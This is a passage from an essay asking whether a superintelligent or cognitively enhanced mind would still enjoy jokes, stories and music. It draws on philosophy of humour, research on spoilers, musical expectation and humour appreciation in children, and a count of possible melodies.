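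In a comment under Pruss's post, Heath White proposes that amusement needs only "ideal surprise", which occurs when something defies what would *ordinarily* be expected. Morreall's later remark that an old punchline still violates our ordinary expectations is similar, and it is hard to reconcile with his argument about God. White asks whether ordinary expectations have any place in a divine mind, which has no need to guess. Pruss replies that they roughly reflect real regularities in the world, and that God would know all of these. White adds that God would know what people expect, and so what they will find funny, but he isn't sure that God would find it funny too.

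Peels argues that God has a sense of humour, both in his handout and in an article, *Does God Have a Sense of Humor?* (2015). One of his arguments is that a sense of humour is intrinsically good, and that God will have one if he can. Another is that humans are made in God's image, so God shares any property of normal adults that doesn't come from their being finite or sinful. Peels thinks a sense of humour is such a property.

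Neither argument does much to answer Morreall. The first assumes that God can have a sense of humour, and the second assumes that humour doesn't come from being finite. If mirth is a reward for catching our own mistakes, as Hurley, Dennett and Adams believe, it probably does come from being finite. The first argument also helps little with minds other than God's, because a superintelligence need not be perfectly good.

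The philosopher Piotr Biłgorajski (2024), in *Does the God of classical theism have a sense of humour?*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Peels. He begins with a joke about a Holocaust survivor who goes to Heaven and tells God a joke about the Holocaust. God says he sees nothing funny in it, and the survivor replies, "I guess you had to be there to get it." Biłgorajski says that a consistent believer must deny that God missed anything, since God knows everything. He then distinguishes a theory of humour, which lets you identify what is funny, from a sense of humour, which disposes you to experience it as funny. God would have the theory but probably not the sense of humour.

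To show this, Biłgorajski goes through the main theories of humour. A perfectly good and unchanging God wouldn't enjoy triumphing over others or over a worse version of himself. He has no inner tensions to release. He also makes no mistakes and is never surprised, so he doesn't need a reward for spotting inconsistencies. Biłgorajski concludes, pending a better theory, that God has no sense of humour.

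But he describes incongruity theory as the view that we notice a clash between a state of affairs and our beliefs about what it "usually is or should be". Someone can believe that bishops don't usually ride unicycles, know for certain that the bishop will arrive on one this afternoon, and still see the clash when he does. Biłgorajski infers too quickly that nothing is incongruous to God because nothing surprises God. His distinction between knowing what is funny and finding it funny still seems right. Given that distinction, the replies to Morreall show at most that omniscience alone doesn't prevent amusement, not that an omniscient being *would* be amused.

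### A mind that knows a lot

Very little of Morreall's argument applies to a superintelligence. It wouldn't be changeless, because it would learn things, turn its attention from one subject to another, and perhaps become more or less playful. It could also come to see something in a new way, since a finite mind can't have considered everything from every angle. And some things would surprise it, because it couldn't always know the result of a long calculation before doing it, or predict what another superintelligence would say.

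The remaining claim is about how often a superintelligence would be surprised. It might foresee almost every joke a human could write, so if amusement requires surprise, human jokes would seldom amuse it. That would still be a serious loss to anyone who hoped it would enjoy *Twelfth Night*.

Peels also discusses an objection to God's sense of humour that doesn't depend on surprise. The objection is that we can laugh only because we forget for a while about all the terrible things in the world, and an omniscient being never forgets them. A superintelligence that was constantly aware of every hospital ward on the planet might likewise find few occasions to laugh. But having information is different from attending to it. A nurse who knows that patients are dying down the corridor may still laugh at a colleague's joke. A mind with much greater capacity could attend to more at once, but whether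 the suffering would then keep it from enjoying jokes depends on how its attention and feelings affect each other, not just on how much it knows.

### Surprise and incongruity

Suppose three people hear the joke "A man walks into a bar. Ouch." Before the last word, Ann gives a probability of 5 per cent that the bar is a metal bar rather than a pub. Ben has heard many jokes of this sort and gives it 50 per cent. Carla has heard this one before and gives it 99 per cent.

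Information theory measures how surprising an outcome is by the logarithm of one divided by its probability, in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The metal bar gives Ann log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits of surprise, Ben exactly 1 bit, and Carla about 0.01. But the incongruity, the clash between the two meanings of "walks into a bar", is the same for all of them.

A large surprise needn't be funny, either. "Thursday" is probably a less likely ending than "Ouch", but "Ouch" is the better joke. If a listener gave "Ouch" one chance in 500 and "Thursday" one in 10,000, "Ouch" would carry about 9 bits of surprise and "Thursday" about 13.3.

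This shows that incongruity theory and the surprise theory make different predictions about a mind that knows what is coming. The surprise theory implies that such a mind would feel almost nothing, whereas incongruity theory allows it to enjoy the clash between the two meanings as much as anyone. Surprise may still make a difference, and Ann may well laugh harder than Carla.

Justine Kao, Roger Levy and Noah Goodman tried to measure the clash in *A Computational Model of Linguistic Humor in Puns* (2016). One of their examples is "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out." The sentence contains "hare" but also makes us think of "hair". Their model assumes that each of the other words may or may not be there because of the topic. It considers every way of dividing the words into those two groups and calculates how probable each meaning is, given the whole sentence.

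They then calculate two quantities, whose formulas *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) sets out. The first is ambiguity, which is high when the sentence supports both meanings:

Ambiguity = −P(hare) log₂ P(hare) − P(hair) log₂ P(hair)

If the two meanings are equally probable, the ambiguity is 1 bit, the maximum for two meanings. If their probabilities are 95 and 5 per cent, it is about 0.29 bits.

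The second quantity is distinctiveness, which is high when *different* words support the two meanings. "Magician" suggests a hare, while "mad" suggests someone pulling out his hair. The model gives each meaning a probability distribution, F, over the sets of words that might support it, and compares the two distributions:

Distinctiveness = D(F_hare‖F_hair) + D(F_hair‖F_hare)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution substitutes for another. Suppose only two words matter. If the hare reading puts 90 per cent of its weight on "magician" and 10 per cent on "mad", and the hair reading does the reverse, the distinctiveness is about 5.1 bits. If both readings rely on the two words equally, it is zero.

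According to *A Unified Framework for Pun Generation with Humor Principles* (2022), the first of the two measures, ambiguity, helped to tell puns from other sentences, while distinctiveness helped to pick out the good and funny puns. An ambiguous sentence needn't be funny. "I went to the bank" could be about money or a river, but nothing in it strongly suggests either meaning.

*Pun Generation with Surprise* (2019) added a measure of surprise. In a sentence about a magician, the word "hare" is surprising right after "pulled his", where we expect "hair", but much less surprising given the mention of a magician. The measure compares these two degrees of surprise. People rated the funniness of 130 sentences: 33 puns, the same 33 puns with the expected word put back in, and 64 ordinary sentences. Surprise distinguished the puns from both other groups, but among the puns, only distinctiveness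 correlated strongly with the ratings.

So surprise seems to help make a sentence a pun, but how well the pun works seems to depend more on how differently the rest of the sentence supports the two meanings. Foreknowledge doesn't change that, because the reader can still see which words suggest "hare" and which suggest "hair". But these are only correlations for one kind of joke, and the raters didn't already know the puns. Other research has looked at people who know what is coming.

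### Spoilers

The psychologists Jonathan Leavitt and Nicholas Christenfeld tested this with fiction in *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories* (2011). They gave 819 students in California short stories by writers such as Agatha Christie, Roald Dahl and Anton Chekhov. The twelve stories included mysteries, stories with an ironic twist and more literary ones. Some students read a story as it was, and others first read a paragraph that gave away the outcome. Both groups then rated the story from 1 to 10.

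On average, the students preferred the spoiled stories. Mysteries scored 7.29 with a spoiler and 6.60 without, twist stories 6.20 and 5.79, and literary stories 5.50 and 5.03. Putting the spoiler paragraph in the story itself, as though the author had written it, made no clear difference. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggested that knowing the ending may make a story easier to follow and leave readers free to notice other things.

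Later studies got different results. In *Spoiler Alert*, Benjamin Johnson and Judith Rosenbaum (2015) had 412 students read short stories after previews, some of which revealed the ending. The students tended to enjoy a story more when its preview did not reveal the ending. In *The Effect of Spoilers on the Enjoyment of Short Stories*, William Levine and colleagues (2016) closely followed the original method and also found that spoilers reduced enjoyment.

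We probably shouldn't conclude that spoilers improve stories. But the original differences were less than one point on a ten-point scale, and neither side found that knowing the ending made a story worthless. Readers who know who the murderer is can still enjoy the dialogue, the characters and the way the author hides the clues. A mind that guessed the murderer on page three could too, if it cared about such things.

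Jokes like the one about the bar are easier to spoil, because they contain little besides the ending. If foresight spoils anything for a superintelligence, it will probably spoil one-liners before novels.

### Hearing it again

Repetition is a further test, because people who have already heard a joke or song know more than a summary of it. In *Differential Sensitivity of Humor Ratings and Mirth Responses* (1986), Igor Gavanski showed people the same cartoons several times. They smiled and laughed less with repetition, but their ratings of the cartoons' funniness were more stable. This fits Biłgorajski's distinction rather well, since we can still judge a cartoon funny after it has mostly stopped amusing us. People who rate an old joke highly may just remember that it is good.

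Repetition spoils music less, up to a point. Karl Szpunar and colleagues (2004), in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, played people pieces of music up to 32 times. Those who listened closely liked the music more after a few hearings but less after many. Those who heard it in the background during another task liked it more the more often they heard it.

Repetition can improve even music that listeners find difficult. For *Aesthetic Responses to Repetition in Unfamiliar Music*, Elizabeth Margulis (2013) edited some excerpts from pieces by the modernist composers Luciano Berio and Elliott Carter, which avoid obvious repetition, so that parts of them repeated. Listeners found the edited versions more enjoyable and interesting, and thought it more likely that a human artist had written them. They had already heard the passages that were repeated, so novelty can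 hardly explain the added enjoyment.

A more intelligent mind might take in a difficult piece at once and get less from a second hearing. Or it might notice so much more in each piece that it had reason to listen more often. We can't tell which from these studies, because they varied how often people heard the music, not how capable the listeners were.

### Chords we half expect

Two studies from 2019 measured musical expectation more directly. Both used a computer model that learns from a large body of music which notes or chords tend to follow which. Before each chord, the model calculates *uncertainty*, which is high if many chords seem about equally likely to come next. After the chord, it calculates *surprise*, which is higher the less likely that chord was.

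In *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure*, Vincent Cheung and colleagues applied such a model to about 80,000 chords from 745 American pop songs. They removed the lyrics and melodies from some of the songs and asked 39 people to rate how pleasant the chords were. Listeners liked a surprising chord when they had been fairly sure something else was coming, and an unsurprising chord when they had been unsure what to expect.

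This suggests that a mind much better than ours at predicting music would less often get two of the pleasures that music gives us. People most enjoy a surprise when they are sure what is coming. Such a mind would usually be sure, but human music would seldom surprise it. We also enjoy hearing an uncertain passage resolve, and the mind would rarely be uncertain. This assumes that its preferences would be similar to those of the 39 people who listened to pop songs.

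In *Predictability and Uncertainty in the Pleasure of Music*, Benjamin Gold and colleagues found that 43 listeners preferred music that was neither very predictable nor very unpredictable. In more uncertain passages, they preferred the music to be more predictable. The researchers then repeated the study with 27 new listeners and played them the same excerpts seven times. The listeners liked the music less as it became familiar, but they still preferred the excerpts of medium complexity.

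By the seventh hearing, the listeners had some idea of what was coming, though seven hearings don't make anyone an expert on a piece. They still liked best the excerpts that were moderately surprising *by the standards of music in general*, so their memory of an excerpt had not simply replaced their ordinary expectations.

### The paradox of suspense

People who have seen *Psycho* five times may still grip the armrest when the detective climbs the stairs. Philosophers call this the paradox of suspense. Three claims each seem true, but they can't all be: suspense requires uncertainty about what will happen, people who know the ending are not uncertain, and those people still feel suspense.

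The philosopher Noël Carroll argues that we can feel suspense even if we only imagine that the outcome is uncertain, just as we can be frightened by a monster that we know doesn't exist. Robert Yanal denies that people who know the ending feel suspense. He thinks most who seem to have forgotten important details, and that those who remember everything feel something else, such as dread of what is coming. Aaron Smuts proposes that suspense comes from a frustrated desire to affect the outcome. For example, we want to warn a detective and can't, whether or not we know what will happen to him.

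The psychologist Richard Gerrig thinks we fail to use our knowledge at the right moment. In *Suspense in the Absence of Uncertainty* (1989), he had people read short texts about well-known events and then judge whether statements about those events were true. One text made it seem doubtful that George Washington would become the first president of the United States. Readers took longer to confirm that he did after reading it than after reading a version that raised no such doubt. The story briefly made a fact they still knew harder to use.

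These answers have different consequences for a mind with an excellent memory. If Yanal is right, it would feel little true suspense at anything it had seen before. If Gerrig is right, its suspense would depend on whether stories could keep it from using what it knows. On Carroll's account, it would need only imagination to feel suspense. On Smuts's, an enhanced film-goer could feel as much suspense as we do, provided she still cared about the detective.

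Music raises a similar problem. Composers sometimes write a deceptive cadence, in which the harmony seems about to reach its home chord but goes to a different one. Many listeners feel this departure even in pieces they know by heart. The psychologist Jamshed Bharucha explained this by distinguishing two kinds of expectation. *Veridical* expectations come from memory of a particular piece, and *schematic* ones from long exposure to a style. When someone who knows the piece hears the deceptive chord, it matches their veridical expectation but violates their schematic expectation of the home chord.

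Timothy Justus and Bharucha (2001), in *Modularity in Musical Processing*, tested whether schematic expectations work automatically. People heard pairs of chords and judged whether the second chord was in tune. They generally did better when the second chord was one that usually follows the first in Western music. Sometimes they heard the pair beforehand, so they knew what was coming. This helped, but they still did better with the usual chord. They seemed unable to switch off the general expectation even when they had better information.

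Optical illusions work in the same way. After measuring the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, we know that they are equally long, but one still looks longer. Something similar may explain why Pruss laughs at his own jokes. He remembers the punchline, but the setup may still automatically make him think of the ordinary meaning. If supporters of the error theory in *Inside Jokes* could count this automatic expectation as a covert belief, repeated jokes would be less of a problem for the theory. But then "belief" would mean something rather weak, since Pruss would "believe" that the bar is a pub while knowing that it isn't.

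### Would a redesigned mind keep both kinds of expectation?

A mind probably needs general expectations as well as particular memories. Suppose a certain chord leads to the home chord nine times out of ten, and a listener learns a piece of music in which it doesn't. She should remember the exception but not change her general expectation much, because the next new piece will probably follow the usual pattern. A superintelligence would have the same reason to keep both, unless it could store every piece separately and never met a new one.

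But it might combine them differently. When our listener hears the piece again, her general expectation gives the deceptive chord a probability of 10 per cent, or 3.3 bits of surprise. Her memory gives it 99 per cent, or about 0.01 bits. If her enjoyment depends on her general expectation, the chord can please her every time, but if it depends on her best overall estimate, the chord will hardly please her after the first hearing. Human brains seem to keep responding to the general expectation to some extent, perhaps because automatic processes have to be fast and can't wait for memory. Somebody who made a mind more accurate by designing it to use all its knowledge at once might remove that response by accident.

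This is a greater danger for a machine built from scratch than for a person who gradually improves her memory. She would already have the automatic expectations and the enjoyment that goes with them, and better recall needn't interfere with either. If it did, she might be able to stop using some memories for an evening, which would be more reliable than waiting ten years to forget a favourite detective novel before rereading it.

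She could also share the joke with somebody who hasn't heard it. People often enjoy showing a friend a film they know well and watching the friend's face at the twist. A mind that understood other people extremely well could follow a newcomer's false expectations in detail, even if it no longer had any of its own, and so could White's God. But to enjoy the friend's surprise as well as follow it, the mind would have to care about the friend, or at least take pleasure in the friend's mistake.

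## Do people enjoy jokes and art less as they grow cleverer?

People already differ a good deal in what they know and how well they reason, so if greater understanding spoils jokes and art, we should see some sign of it among them. Adults might laugh less than they did as children, clever adults might laugh less than other adults, and trained musicians might get little enjoyment from concerts.

### Jokes that children have just grown into

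A man orders a pizza, and the waiter asks whether he wants it cut into six slices or eight. "Six," he says. "I could never eat eight." To get this joke, a child has to know that cutting a pizza into more slices doesn't make more pizza. Psychologists call this conservation, and children usually start to grasp it between the ages of about six and eight. A younger child may think the man is right. Most adults see the mistake at once and don't laugh much.

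The psychologists Edward Zigler, Jacob Levine and Laurence Gould suspected that children laugh most at jokes that are neither too easy nor too hard for them. In 1966 they showed 25 cartoons to primary-school children. From second to fourth grade, roughly ages seven to ten, children who understood more of the cartoons also showed more mirth, and there was some evidence that they laughed most at cartoons they could only just understand. *Cognitive challenge as a factor in children's humor appreciation* (Zigler, Levine and Gould, 1967) tested the idea on third-, fifth- and seventh-graders, using some cartoons that were nearly impossible to understand. Understanding rose steadily with age, but mirth rose and then fell, peaking where the cartoons were a suitable challenge. Zigler and his colleagues called this the cognitive congruency principle. *The Relationship Between Operational Level and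 Children's Comprehension, Appreciation and Memory* (Schwager, 1983) summarises both studies.

Easy cartoons may be less funny just because they are worse cartoons. McGhee (1976), in *Children's Appreciation of Humor*, addressed this by comparing how different children responded to the same jokes. Some jokes broke the rule of conservation, which says that an amount stays the same when only its shape changes. Others broke the rule of class inclusion, which says that anything in a smaller group also belongs to the larger group that contains it. For example, a woman who is told that a café doesn't allow animals replies that hers is a dog. Children enjoyed the jokes most soon after they had acquired the concept, and less if they hadn't acquired it yet or had mastered it several years before.

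Schwager ran a similar test on 80 children. Sixty were between six and nine, and some had both concepts, some had only class inclusion and some had neither. The other twenty were between ten and twelve and had both. She recorded how much the children smiled and laughed, and asked them how funny the jokes were. Among the younger children, those who had the concepts smiled and laughed more than children of the same age who didn't. They also smiled and laughed more than the ten- to twelve-year-olds, and rated the jokes funnier.

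The first of these results probably comes from having the concept, since the younger children were all of similar ages. The comparison with the older children is less secure, because twelve-year-olds differ from seven-year-olds in other ways, and may not want to be seen giggling at a joke for little children. *Humor appreciation in children* found a further problem with ratings: younger children rated even the control cartoons as funnier than older children did, so funniness ratings seem to fall with age partly because older children discriminate more. Smiling and laughter were less affected by this, and children with greater intellectual ability smiled and laughed more.

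These studies suggest that as children learn more, they stop enjoying some jokes and start enjoying others. The twelve-year-old has tired of the pizza joke but understands jokes that would baffle a child of six. The same would happen with a joke book that had ten levels of difficulty, if readers enjoyed only the jokes at their own level and the level below. A reader who moved from level three to level eight would still have two levels of jokes to enjoy, but a reader at level twelve would enjoy nothing in the book. If this pattern applies to a superintelligence, human jokes would probably be too easy for it, and it would need somebody to write harder ones.

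Some evidence suggests the reverse happens in old age. Schaier and Cicirelli (1976) studied people between 50 and 80 and found that the older ones understood jokes less well but rated them funnier. They concluded that the jokes had become a challenge again. Participants who had partly lost their grasp of conservation, the idea that an amount stays the same when its shape changes, both understood and enjoyed jokes about it less, though this wasn't true of other jokes. So a joke might become funnier as a person's abilities decline, until they no longer get it.

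But people of 80 also grew up with different jokes from people of 50, and age changes people's attitudes as well as their abilities. When Willibald Ruch and colleagues (1990) tested more than 4,000 Germans between 14 and 66, older participants preferred jokes that resolve their incongruity, and younger ones preferred nonsense. Differences in conservatism fully accounted for this age difference. A cleverer mind might therefore not prefer more complicated jokes, since tastes also depend on things other than ability.

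### Clever adults

Children's understanding grows so much in a few years that researchers can see them begin to understand a joke and later find it too easy. Adults differ less from one another, and most studies of them compare scores on intelligence tests. Many of these studies test whether intelligent people are better at *making* jokes, which is a separate question from whether they enjoy them.

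Greengross and Miller (2011), in *Humor ability reveals intelligence, predicts mating success, and is higher in males*, gave 400 students at the University of New Mexico tests of vocabulary and abstract reasoning. The students then had ten minutes to write funny captions for three *New Yorker* cartoons. Six judges rated every caption without knowing who had written it, and thought most of them weren't funny at all. The correlation between funniness and vocabulary was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For abstract reasoning it was 0.25. Vocabulary therefore accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in how funny the students were, and abstract reasoning for about 6 per cent.

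Smaller studies found a similar pattern. Greengross and Miller report that Feingold and Mazzella (1991) tested 147 people, including Harvard graduate students and volunteers from Central Park, and found correlations of 0.31 to 0.52 between humour and vocabulary. Howrigan and MacDonald (2008) found weaker correlations, of 0.12 to 0.23, between humour and general intelligence among 185 students in California. Howrigan warned in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Survival of the funniest* that "by no means is this saying humor is intelligence."

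The link between intelligence and being funny may also depend on who takes the test. Greengross (2009) compared students with professional comedians. The comedians were funnier on average, but the more intelligent comedians were no funnier than the rest. Perhaps practice matters more than intelligence for professionals, or perhaps all successful comedians are clever enough. These studies also measured humour through set tasks, such as writing captions or making funny drawings. Driebe (2021) pointed out that nobody had tested whether people who score higher on intelligence tests are funnier in live conversation.

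A superintelligence would presumably write very good captions, but we can infer little from that about whether it would enjoy them. In *Cognitive and emotional demands of black humour processing*, a study of enjoyment that newspapers often quote, Willinger, Hergovich and colleagues (2017) showed 156 adults twelve cartoons by the German cartoonist Uli Stein about death, disease and disability. In one, a woman finds that her husband has hanged himself with his tie, and complains to her friend that he is wearing the green tie with the blue suit again. The participants rated the cartoons on four-point scales and took tests of verbal and nonverbal intelligence, mood and aggressiveness.

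Willinger and her colleagues used a statistical method to sort people with similar results into three groups. The group that understood and liked the cartoons best, with 65 people, also had the highest intelligence scores, averaging 110 on the verbal test and 118 on the nonverbal one, and the least aggression. Another group, of 50 people, had average intelligence, was in the worst mood and liked the cartoons least. The Independent reported the study under the headline *Laughing at black humour is a sign of high intelligence, study suggests*.

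But across all 156 people, there was almost no correlation between intelligence and liking the cartoons (−0.03 for verbal intelligence and −0.04 for nonverbal). Intelligence correlated weakly with understanding them (0.16 and 0.18). The sorting method used both liking and intelligence to form the groups, so it is not surprising that the groups differed in both.

The published figures may also contain a mistake. The three groups had average liking scores of 3.0, 2.4 and 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 4. Together with the gaps in nonverbal intelligence, differences that large should produce a correlation of about 0.4 between intelligence and liking across the whole sample, unless the cleverer people *within* each group liked the cartoons much less, which seems unlikely. The liking score also combined four ratings, including how surprising and how novel the cartoons seemed, so it doesn't measure amusement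 alone.

The study is therefore poor evidence that clever people enjoy black humour more. It also gives no sign that they enjoy it *less*, which matters more here. Liking was more clearly related to mood than to intelligence, although the correlation with mood was still small (−0.19). This fits the idea that people need to feel reasonably safe and cheerful to find a violation funny. If this pattern holds more widely, whether an enhanced person laughed at a joke might depend as much on her mood as on her intelligence.

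### People with trained taste

Someone can know a great deal about music without being unusually intelligent, so expertise is a separate test. J. David Smith and Robert Melara (1990) asked people with different amounts of musical training to judge short chord progressions, some conventional and some unusual. Novices tended to prefer the conventional ones, and experts the unusual ones. This looks like cognitive congruency again, since a progression that still sounds fresh to a beginner may bore someone who has heard it many times.

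The study doesn't show whether the experts enjoyed music more or less overall. We also can't tell how much of the difference training caused, because people who already liked strange harmonies would have been more likely to study music theory. A fairer test would measure people's enjoyment before they trained and again years later, and would include those who gave up.

### Darwin and the rainbow

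In the autobiography he wrote in 1876, Charles Darwin recalled that he had loved Milton, Wordsworth and Shelley until he was thirty or so, and had taken intense delight in Shakespeare as a schoolboy. By 1876 he couldn't bear to read a line of poetry. He had recently tried Shakespeare again and found it so dull that it nauseated him. He had also almost lost his taste for pictures and music, which mostly set him thinking about his work. He wrote that his mind seemed to have become "a kind of machine for grinding general laws out of large collections of facts".

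Some people fear that a superintelligence would lose its taste for poetry and music, as Darwin did, but Darwin didn't blame his intelligence. He suspected that part of his brain had wasted away from lack of use, and said that if he could live again he would read some poetry and listen to some music every week. He supposed that somebody with a better mind than his would not have suffered the loss. He also still loved novels, which his family read aloud to him.

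Darwin's explanation of his own tastes isn't strong evidence, since he was one elderly man who had been ill for much of his life. If he was right, the danger lies in spending decades on a single kind of thinking, which a mind of any ability could do. An enhanced scientist who could do vastly more research might be especially tempted never to read poetry, but she could also follow Darwin's rule and set aside an evening a week for it. A machine built only to do research might never acquire the taste.

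John Keats worried instead that understanding a thing takes away its charm. In his poem *Lamia* (1820), he complains that philosophy, meaning what we now call science, will "unweave a rainbow". He says that because we know what the rainbow is made of, it has joined the "dull catalogue of common things". If he was right, a mind that could explain everything would find nothing beautiful.

In a 1981 BBC interview, the physicist Richard Feynman gave the usual reply, that knowing more about a flower could only add to the excitement. An artist friend had told him that a scientist takes a flower apart until it becomes dull. Feynman answered that he could see the same beauty his friend saw, and could also think about the cells inside the flower and how its colours evolved to attract insects.

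The story of *Lamia* suggests why both men might have had a point. A young man is about to marry a beautiful woman when a philosopher recognises her as a serpent in disguise, and she vanishes. The philosopher exposed a falsehood, whereas Newton explained something real, and the rainbow looks the same to people who know about refraction. Yudkowsky makes this distinction in *Explaining vs. Explaining Away* (2008), where he notes that Keats also mourned the gnomes that used to live in mines. Science explained the gnomes away by showing that they didn't exist. Someone who loves a painting because she believes it is a Vermeer may lose that pleasure when she learns it is a forgery, but not when she learns how Vermeer mixed his blue.

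But Feynman was too optimistic in saying that knowledge *only* adds. Part of the pleasure of a riddle or a joke is working it out, and an explanation can take that away. Explanations don't always help with music or painting either. In *When Program Notes Don't Help* (2010), Margulis found that listeners with no special musical training enjoyed excerpts from Beethoven's string quartets less if they had first read a description. Helmut Leder and colleagues found in *Entitling Art* (2006) that titles offering an interpretation helped people understand abstract paintings but didn't make them like the paintings more.

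Feynman spent his life acquiring the understanding he brought to a flower, whereas these listeners had only read a paragraph of programme notes. They may also have listened less closely because they were trying to match the music to a description. So these experiments don't show that a mind with a deep understanding of Beethoven would enjoy him less, though they do count against assuming that it would enjoy him more.

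### Why stop at the best human ear?

Bostrom argues that more ability would probably be worth having for its own sake, even beyond the human range. He starts from the observation, which he admits is anecdotal, that someone with a gift for music usually works harder to develop their musical ability than someone without one. By contrast, an extra 100 dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper.

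A brilliant violinist may practise because a slight improvement will win her a solo career. To exclude such rewards, Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with all the books, paints and musical instruments they want. He guesses that the most gifted would still be at least as likely as the others to develop their gifts. If so, they find the improvement rewarding in itself. It would be a strange coincidence if improvements were rewarding up to the best musical ear any human has now and worthless beyond it. Bostrom assumes that people who have a capacity to a high degree are generally better judges of its value.

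He raises a problem with this in a note. The gifted may be gifted because they always wanted to be. A child who loves the piano practises for ten years and becomes very good, while another gives up after a month. As an adult, the good pianist will be keener to improve, but she was already keener at six. Her enthusiasm wouldn't show that she had discovered something about great musicianship that the other can't see.

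Wanting to improve also isn't the same as enjoying what one has. A violinist may long for a better ear and still suffer through amateur concerts that her neighbours love. In another note, Bostrom says it would be harder to establish whether each further gain in ability is worth more than the last, less, or the same. Yet later in the same paper he writes that for many cognitive faculties the value of improvement seems to increase with ability, which is a stronger claim than his examples support.

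The point about coincidence is more convincing, though only for abilities just beyond the human maximum. It would be odd if greater ability stopped making life more enjoyable at exactly the highest level any human has reached, but it could still stop doing so far beyond that level. So Bostrom gives us some reason to expect that a person with a slightly better ear than any living musician would be glad of it, and much less reason to expect the same of a mind a thousand times more capable.

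### From apes to people, and further

The cleverest and least clever adults in these studies were still much more like each other than like any superintelligence. To find a bigger gap in intelligence among living things, we have to compare species.

Great apes tease, though they don't tell jokes. Eckert, Winkler and Cartmill (2020) suggested in *Just kidding* that this teasing may be an evolutionary precursor of joking. Human babies tease from about eight months, before they can talk. For instance, they hold out a toy, snatch it back and watch their parent's face.

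Laumer, Winkler and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous playful teasing in four great ape species*, looked for playful teasing in 75 hours of video of chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans in zoos. They found 142 clear cases and 18 ways of teasing, most commonly poking, hitting and getting in another ape's way. In 87 per cent of cases the teaser looked at the other ape's face, apparently to see the reaction. If the other ape reacted little or not at all, the teaser usually did the same thing again. Most teasing began when the apes were relaxed. Since all four species and human babies tease, Laumer and her colleagues think that our common ancestor probably had the mental abilities behind it at least 13 million years ago.

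We don't know whether the apes found any of this funny. The researchers judged that the teaser and the victim were both enjoying themselves, or at least relaxed, in only about 40 per cent of cases, and the victim's most common first response was to ignore the teaser. The researchers watched one group of each species, and more than half of the cases came from chimpanzees. One young orangutan and one young gorilla did all of the teasing recorded for their species. Adults teased less than juveniles and almost never teased each other, though this may be partly because the cameras followed juveniles.

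Still, if joking began as teasing, humour became much richer as our ancestors grew more intelligent. Adult humans kept teasing each other and added puns and satire. This is hard to reconcile with the view that humour is a symptom of limited intelligence and disappears as minds improve. But it is a single case, and our ancestors changed in many other ways over the same period. They acquired language and lived in larger groups, either of which might explain the richer humour better than intelligence does. Human intelligence also evolved in animals that already played, whereas an engineer can start with something that never did.

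The correlations from the adult studies are the least useful guide to minds more intelligent than ours. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it isn't clear what score a superintelligence would have. Even if liking cartoons is unrelated to intelligence among 156 adults, it might rise or fall sharply at some level of intelligence above the cleverest of them.

The experiments with children may be a better guide, because they concern how well a joke's difficulty matches the listener's ability, and any mind that learns will find some things easier than it used to. But the results also depend on children enjoying a moderate challenge. An enhanced person would probably still enjoy one, and so would be likely to outgrow old jokes and look for harder ones. A machine might have no preference for moderate challenges.

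We can't predict what her harder jokes would be like, just as someone who had only watched apes poke each other couldn't have foreseen the pizza joke. Each new concept she learned could make new jokes possible. But McGhee's children found such jokes less funny within a few years, and a mind that learned much faster might tire of them much sooner.

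## Would a far better learner run out of things to enjoy?

In his early twenties, the philosopher John Stuart Mill worried that the world would run out of music. He was recovering from a depression that had begun in 1826, and the melodies of Weber's opera *Oberon* gave him great pleasure. But he recalled in his *Autobiography* thinking that we tire of a mere tune once we know it well, so we need either a break from it or new ones. An octave has only "five tones and two semi-tones", which composers can combine in a limited number of ways. Few of those combinations are beautiful, and he supposed that Mozart, Weber and others had already found most of the beautiful ones.

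Mill later compared his worry that new music would run out to that of the philosophers of Laputa in *Gulliver's Travels*, who feared that the sun would burn out. A mind that learned much faster than Mill might have more reason to worry, since it would tire of each tune sooner.

### Counting melodies

If we use the twelve notes of the modern octave and ignore rhythm, there are 12ⁿ melodies of n notes. The last column shows how long a mind would take to hear them all at a billion melodies a second.

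| Notes in the melody | Possible melodies | Time to hear them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 430 million | less than half a second |
| 16 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | about six years |
| 32 | 3.4 × 10³⁴ | about 10¹⁸ years |

The last figure is nearly 80 million times the age of the universe, so a very fast mind could exhaust short melodies but not moderately long ones.

Damien Riehl, a musician and copyright lawyer, and Noah Rubin, a musician and programmer, have used software to list every twelve-note melody that uses only eight pitches. There are 8¹² of these, or 68,719,476,736 according to Input, an online magazine. Freethink's *This algorithm just generated 68 billion unique melodies* gives the speed as 300,000 a second, at which the job takes less than three days. Riehl and Rubin put the melodies in the public domain to protect songwriters from lawsuits over accidental copying. The project's page,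 *All the Music*, gives a later total of 471 billion. It also describes the catalogue as effectively every melody that anyone has written or ever can, which can't be right, because at the same speed the software would need about 500 million years to list the 24-note melodies from the same eight pitches.

Songwriters do repeat each other by accident, though. Magnus (2022), in *Interlude*, cites Sam Smith's "Stay With Me", which resembles "I Won't Back Down" by Tom Petty and Jeff Lynne. Petty accepted that the resemblance was accidental, and he and Lynne received co-writing credits on Smith's song. Magnus agrees with Mill that a simple pop song allows only a limited number of melodies, but points out that there might still be too many good ones for musicians to write in the lifetime of the universe.

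### Which combinations are worth hearing?

Most combinations of notes are not worth hearing, and many of the rest are nearly the same. Changing one note of a 32-note melody can produce 352 other melodies, which most listeners would hear as the original with a mistake. Suppose only one 32-note melody in a trillion is beautiful. A mind that heard a billion beautiful melodies a second would then finish them in about a million years. Nobody knows the true proportion, so we can infer little from the number of combinations about how long the good ones would last.

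The count also leaves out most of what people enjoy in music. Mermikides (2024), in *Is Music Infinite?*, objects that Riehl's list has no harmony, no timbre and no interpretation by a performer. The hard drive may contain a Bulgarian choir's melody, but not the sound of the choir. Mermikides therefore counts recordings instead. A 74-minute CD holds about 5.2 billion bits, so there are 2^5,200,000,000 possible CDs, a number more than 1.5 billion digits long. Nearly all of them would be hiss, but they include every possible performance of that length, at least at CD quality. Recorded music of a given length is therefore finite, although no mind could play more than a negligible fraction of it.

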